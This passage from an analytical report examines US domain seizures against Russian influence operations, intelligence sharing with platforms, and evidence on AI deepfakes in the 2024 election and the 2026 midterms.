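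For both seizures, prosecutors started from sanctions law, so they did not have to show that the propaganda was false, that AI had produced it or that it was about an election. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president forbid Americans to do business with named foreigners, and the Treasury had put Kiriyenko on its sanctions list in 2021 and SDA and Structura in March 2024. When an American company leases a domain to people working for them, it supplies a service to someone under sanctions, even if it doesn't know who the customer is, and the customer has caused a sanctions violation.

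The lease payments also counted as money laundering, which covers not only hiding the proceeds of a crime but also sending money into the United States to promote certain crimes, including sanctions violations. Federal law allows the government to seize property involved in money laundering, which here meant the domains. The payments could be tiny. For example, one Doppelganger operator leased the domain rrn.media for $42.90.

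Many of the leases began before SDA and Structura were sanctioned, which is probably one reason the FBI agent took such care to show that Kiriyenko, whom the Treasury had sanctioned earlier, controlled the whole operation. The Justice Department used the same reasoning for the bot farm, with the FSB as the customer.

Prosecutors also argued that some of the Doppelganger sites involved criminal trademark counterfeiting. The copies of The Washington Post, Fox News and the Forward, a Jewish news outlet, displayed registered trademarks, and federal law makes it a crime to traffic in goods or services under a counterfeit mark. A court can order the forfeiture of property used in this crime.

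These seizures are the best evidence for Monaco's view that existing law could deal with AI. The legal theory would have been the same if Russians had written every word themselves, and it avoided most of the free speech problems that complicate a case like Douglass Mackey's, because the government acted on who had paid for the domains and how. Seizing the domains was also quick, since an agent only had to show a judge probable cause. But the method works only against people who are under sanctions or steal a trademark, and usually only when they buy something from an American company. It also doesn't stop an American who sincerely agrees with an Election Watch article from sharing it.

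### Whether the operations came back

The seizure of the two bot-farm domains probably disrupted the operation. CyberScoop reported that an FBI official predicted a "significant impact" because Meliorator relied on email addresses at those domains to receive the codes X sends to verify accounts. X also suspended the accounts that were still active. There seems to be no public report of Meliorator returning, although new software under another name would be hard to recognise.

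Doppelganger was more resilient. In July 2023 Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, exposed its main site, rrn.world. A week later an operator leased rrn.media as a replacement. After 50statesoflie.com went offline, a site with the same branding was running at 50statesoflie.media. The German Marshall Fund's *DOJ vs. Doppelganger* concluded after the September seizure that American action had not deterred the country's adversaries, who were refining their methods. The network was active again before Germany's election of February 2025. When a domain is seized, the operators lose some time and whatever audience the old links had, but they can register a new one for less than $50.

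The number of people Doppelganger influenced is much harder to estimate. Viginum counted more than 160 Facebook pages and 600 sponsored posts in the first half of 2023, and SDA set itself a target of 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany, but these figures measure effort rather than influence. The FBI agent described the operation's plans at length but did not estimate how many Americans had read the fake sites. In a planning document that the Justice Department published, SDA's own staff called it "ineffective" to post links to their sites in comments, because social networks treated the links as spam and deleted them.

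Publicity may have made Doppelganger look more powerful than it was. SDA kept a file of 15 reports and articles about the operation, from Meta, Microsoft, The Washington Post, Le Monde and others. According to the file's introduction, Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". As a contractor, SDA had to justify its budget to the Kremlin. Such coverage would have helped it do so, as would Monaco's description of the campaign as "a calculated effort to subvert our election".

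The same documents also show why exposing such operations helps. Once researchers had identified the fake sites, social media companies blocked them and SDA had to plan ways round the blocks. The European Union imposed sanctions in July 2023. Exposure also warns readers, who have little chance of spotting a convincing copy of The Washington Post unless they know such copies exist. In July 2024 unknown people took over rrn.world, renamed it Rotten Reliable News and published details of how Doppelganger worked, much of which the FBI agent knew to be accurate.

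On balance, the department was right to publish, but it would have done better to say plainly how small the known audience was, because fear that Russian propaganda is everywhere helps Russia.

### Sharing intelligence with social media companies

The government can seize a domain, but only a social media company can easily remove thousands of fake accounts from its network. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, set up in 2017, therefore told companies when it had intelligence that a foreign government was behind particular accounts. Under the procedure in force in 2024, the FBI needed strong evidence of a foreign link before it shared a lead, and it had to make clear that the company was not obliged to act.

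Critics objected that this was indirect censorship. A company that worries about regulation or investigation may treat a tip from the FBI as an order, even if the FBI calls it information. Missouri and Louisiana made a broader version of this argument in a lawsuit against the federal government, and the FBI withheld most briefings from companies during the case. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the states and the individual plaintiffs had no standing, so it did not decide when persuasion becomes coercion. In her CSIS article a few weeks later, Harding still described the rules for agencies as unclear and sometimes contradictory.

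Monaco's answer was that the government shares what it knows and the companies decide for themselves what to do. The bot farm fits this description fairly well. X had already suspended many of the accounts before the government acted, and it voluntarily suspended the rest for breaking its terms of service. Removing fictional people, such as the bot farm's man from Minneapolis, does little harm to free speech. The objection has more force when Americans have joined in, because a real person may be sharing the same message as a bot, and outsiders cannot always tell them apart. A rule that limits tips to accounts with a demonstrated foreign operator solves most of this problem if agents follow it.

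On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in a memo, writing that this would free resources for more pressing priorities and end the risk of abuse. She also told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act only for conduct that resembled traditional espionage, which may make a case like the one against the RT employees harder to bring. The laws behind the domain seizures have not changed, and FBI field offices like the one in Philadelphia, which investigated Doppelganger, can still use them. But the FBI no longer has a central team to look for such accounts and tell the companies about them.

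## How far the 2024 election bore the warnings out

Deepfakes are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to find out who saw them and harder still to find out whether they changed any votes. Counts leave out fakes that nobody reported, and view figures include bots, repeat viewers and people who clicked only for amusement. To measure an effect on votes, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and nobody seems to have done this for the best-known fakes of 2024. Monaco mostly predicted that people would use AI in certain ways. A count can test those predictions, but it is little help in judging whether the danger was as large as she suggested.

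### What the intelligence agencies saw

In the week that Monaco told the Atlantic Council that AI was fuelling all the threats to the election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published one of its regular campaign bulletins. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* said that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of foreign influence operations, but that the agencies had not seen it "revolutionize" them. Monaco was right that AI was speeding up these operations, but the agencies did not support her claim that it was fuelling all the threats.

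They did confirm what Monaco said about particular countries. Russia made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though it spread some of it more widely than the rest. Much of it attacked Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, or stirred up arguments over immigration. Iran used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish, for voters on both left and right. China used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to sharpen American disputes over drugs and abortion, but was not trying to change the election result.

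The agencies thought the risk depended on whether foreign governments could bypass the limits built into AI tools, develop good models of their own and reach the right people with the results. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, Chinese and Iranian operatives had prepared AI-generated content for the 2020 election but decided not to release it.

The agencies expected more AI-generated posts as election day approached. But in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024*, they judged that foreign governments almost certainly could not manipulate the voting process enough to affect the presidential result without being detected. Monaco had expressed similar confidence, and events supported her. After the vote, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said malicious activity had not materially affected the security or integrity of election infrastructure.

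### The fake videos of the last weeks

The most prominent foreign fakes that autumn came from a Russian network that Microsoft calls Storm-1516. Clemson University researchers tied it to at least 52 false stories between August 2023 and early October 2024 (Tuquero, 2024, *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day*). The network typically filmed somebody telling a lie, put the video on a fake news site or paid an influencer to post it, and relied on sympathetic accounts to spread it.

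Most of the performers appear to have been real people. In a video from early September, a woman calling herself Alicia Brown said that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011. The story appeared under the name of a San Francisco news station that did not exist. *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm* (Swenson, 2024) reported that social media users watched the video millions of times. The intelligence agencies concluded that Russian actors had staged it.

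In late October another video showed someone opening fake postal ballots from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and tearing up the ones marked for Trump. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, told PolitiFact that Storm-1516 "routinely employs actors" from the immigrant community in St Petersburg. A week later, in a 20-second clip, a man who said he was from Haiti held up several Georgia identity cards and promised to vote repeatedly for Harris. The American who first posted the clip told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100. Each video got hundreds of thousands of views, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. The agencies blamed Russia for each within about a day. ODNI (2024) and its partners wrote that Russians had "manufactured" the Georgia clip, but their statement did not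 mention AI.

Experts disagreed about whether AI was used to make a video in which a man claiming to be Matthew Metro, a former pupil of Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, accused Walz of sexual abuse. The real Metro told The Washington Post that he was not the man in the video and that the story was false. Euronews (2024) put the video through TrueMedia.org, a detection service, which found signs of AI in both picture and sound. In Williams (2024), *Deepfake or cheapfake?*, one academic called it a likely deepfake, partly because the man's upper and lower teeth seemed to merge. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, tested the voice, face and lip movements separately and found only minor signs of AI in the audio. He thought an impersonator was more likely. Farid is probably right, since his tests were more specific and an impersonator would fit the network's usual method.

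AI more likely played a part in a video accusing Harris and her husband of taking $500,000 from the rapper Sean Combs for a tip about police raids. It showed a man in a car, his face blurred, whose gestures did not match his words. *In another sign of Russian influence* (Sherman, 2024) cites an AI specialist who said that someone had probably laid an altered voice over existing footage. *NO Actual Evidence Rapper P. Diddy Paid Harris and Emhoff $500,000* (Thompson, 2024) reported that three detection tools had found substantial evidence of AI-generated audio. The day before the election, CISA (2024) and its partners attributed another video to Russia. It was a fake interview about fraud in Arizona, and they did not say how the Russians had made it.

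Of these six videos, four probably relied on actors and one on an AI-altered voice. The most direct disruption of voting, which needed neither, came on election day, when bomb threats briefly stopped voting at two polling places in Georgia. The state's top election official said the threats came from Russia.

### The Moscow group with its own AI server

AI was more useful to the Russians for the websites accompanying the videos. The Combs story appeared on a site called Patriot Voice, which published more than 1,000 articles in three months. Linvill told Thompson that most of the site's content seemed to be real news stories rewritten with AI to make the site look like a regularly updated news page.

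In December 2024 the U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow group that it accused of working for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the center's staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly and placed them on at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, so that each story seemed to confirm the others. They built their own server to run the AI tools because foreign web-hosting companies would have blocked them. The GRU helped pay for the websites, the server and the rent on the apartment that housed it.

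The Treasury's announcement was the best official support for Monaco's warnings in 2024. Russian operatives used the server to get round one of the obstacles that the agencies had described in September, and the Treasury also accused the group of directing and paying for deepfakes of candidates. But the announcement contained no audience figures, and it described a manipulated video about a vice-presidential candidate without specifying that AI had altered it.

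### Counting the deepfakes

The most detailed review of individual cases is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They examined all 78 cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from 2024 elections around the world, judged whether each was meant to deceive, and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

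Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. Some were satire or chatbot mistakes, and in one, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan thought that a photo editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election.

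Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation. They argued that AI makes lies cheaper to produce, but that the hard part is getting people to see and believe them. The people who believe them mostly held similar views already, so a crude fake often works as well as an AI-generated one. The Russian videos fit this argument closely.

The cost estimate is the weaker part of the study. A few hundred dollars per fake is cheap if someone needs only one, but it adds up over a thousand, and a voice actor may refuse the work or talk about it later. According to PolitiFact, the magician who made the fake Biden recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. AI matters more to someone who wants many versions or wants to work alone than to someone who needs a single video.

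Meta's figures also suggest that deepfakes were a small part of the problem. In Clegg (2024), *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, the company reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections, including those in the United States, India and the European Union. It also reported that covert influence networks had made "only incremental" gains from generative AI. Meta has an interest in saying that its services were safe, and its percentage doesn't measure how many people saw the fakes. Still, if AI fakes had been widespread on Facebook, its fact-checkers would probably have rated more of them.

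### What the counts could have missed

These counts are least reliable for deception spread privately. A voice message shared within one family, or a call to a single voter, may never reach a fact-checker. The New Hampshire robocall went to thousands of people, so somebody was almost certain to report it, but a hundred calls in one town might have gone unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that WIRED's list may have many gaps. They point out that a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has only 133 entries, but that list may well miss the same private messages.

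Deepfakes may also have been rare because people took the warnings seriously. Meta's image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of the main American candidates and President Biden in the month before the election, and ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of American politicians. But many of these requests were presumably jokes, and a determined faker could use other software. Better evidence comes from Doppelganger, the Russian network whose domains the Justice Department had seized in September. Meta blocked most of the network's attempts to reach Americans in October and November before any user saw them, and the network largely stopped posting links to its sites on Meta's platforms.

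Preparation probably limited the damage too. According to iNFOnews' *A staged video claimed to show someone destroying ballots*, officials had planned for such fakes and responded quickly to both the Bucks County video and the New Hampshire calls. But limiting the damage from a deepfake is different from deterring someone from making one. Storm-1516 is a problem for the deterrence argument. Its operators used AI for their websites but hired people to appear on camera. Fear of American prosecutors cannot explain that choice, because the staged videos were just as likely to anger prosecutors. The operators probably used actors because actors were good enough for their purposes.

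A third reply is that deepfakes do harm by making people doubt genuine recordings. A politician caught on tape can claim that AI made the tape, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Even when nobody makes a false claim, people may start to mistake genuine recordings for AI. In May 2024 a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell speaking in favour of immigration looked fake because her lips and words did not match. Verdict reported that it was a genuine video from 2015 that people were sharing as if it were new. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that the liar's dividend is a real danger but leave it out of their count, so the small number of deepfakes they found is not evidence against this harm.

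But this argument also counts against some of the warnings. *Don't Panic Yet*, another Knight Institute review, includes the argument that alarm about AI in elections could itself reduce trust in democracy. Warning people about fakes is likely to make them a little more suspicious of everything. In October the agencies named a particular video and a culprit, which seems better than telling voters that AI was fuelling every threat, because it gave people something specific to disbelieve.

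### Evidence from 2025 and the 2026 midterms

The prediction that people would use AI to impersonate candidates has gained the most support since 2024. By 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had counted 220 AI-generated ads in the midterm campaign, with $137 million spent on them, mostly by Republicans (Solender, 2026, *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*). The count had been 164 in early September. The $137 million was still only a little over 1% of total ad spending, which *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* put at more than $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026). Some of the ads were harmless, such as one featuring a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children in New York.

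Others were much closer to what Monaco had feared. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran a realistic video of his opponent, James Talarico, drawing in a Bible with crayons and announcing that "God was nonbinary". Talarico had made similar remarks, but the scene was invented, and a notice about AI appeared only after 20 seconds. A Republican group in Georgia showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and did not disclose its use of AI. State law does not require disclosure. In Michigan, an ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, at a board game with a card reading "Death to America". That ad included written and spoken disclosures.

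The El-Sayed ad also supports Monaco's warning that AI would be used to inflame people. A researcher had already told PolitiFact that deepfakes in 2024 seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus". Monaco talked about foreign adversaries and criminals. She did not foresee that the best-documented deepfakes of 2026 would come from American campaigns and their allies, who often put their names on them. Her answer that "the law applies" is not much use here. Solender reported that four states ban some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require disclosure, but Congress has still not filled the gap in federal law. There is no good evidence yet of how many votes the ads changed.

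Monaco's claims about foreign governments have also gained some support, though less. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), from the research company Graphika, reviewed nine influence operations, most of them linked to Russia or China. AI had made them faster and larger, but the content was usually poor and few real people engaged with it. CopyCop, a network linked to the Moscow group that the Treasury sanctioned, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its operators sometimes left their instructions to the AI in the published articles. One pro-Chinese network on YouTube had 120 million views, yet some of its videos had no comments.

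Researchers are more likely to catch clumsy operations than good ones, so Graphika's sample may make AI propaganda look cruder than it is. Two Six Technologies, which studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, concluded that their operators were using AI to stand out from low-quality content and avoid detection. The company sells this kind of analysis, so its conclusion calls for some caution, but the trend is plausible now that the tools are so much better.

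Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, show that results are still mixed. Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. They also used it to write updates for their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. But much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Some of the operation's false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. An Iranian group invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under their names, but its AI-written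 social media comments attracted little attention. Foreign governments now use AI routinely, as Monaco said they would, but they still seem to do best when they get real people to lend them credibility.

Her other predictions look no stronger than they did at the end of 2024. Nobody repeated the New Hampshire robocall during that year's campaign, and the evidence from 2026 is about attack ads, not false voting instructions. The department's published cases of threats against election workers still include none involving AI. The day before the 2024 election, the agencies warned of a more indirect danger, that fake videos about fraud could incite violence against election officials. Someone who believes such a video may threaten an official by phone, whether it used an actor or AI.
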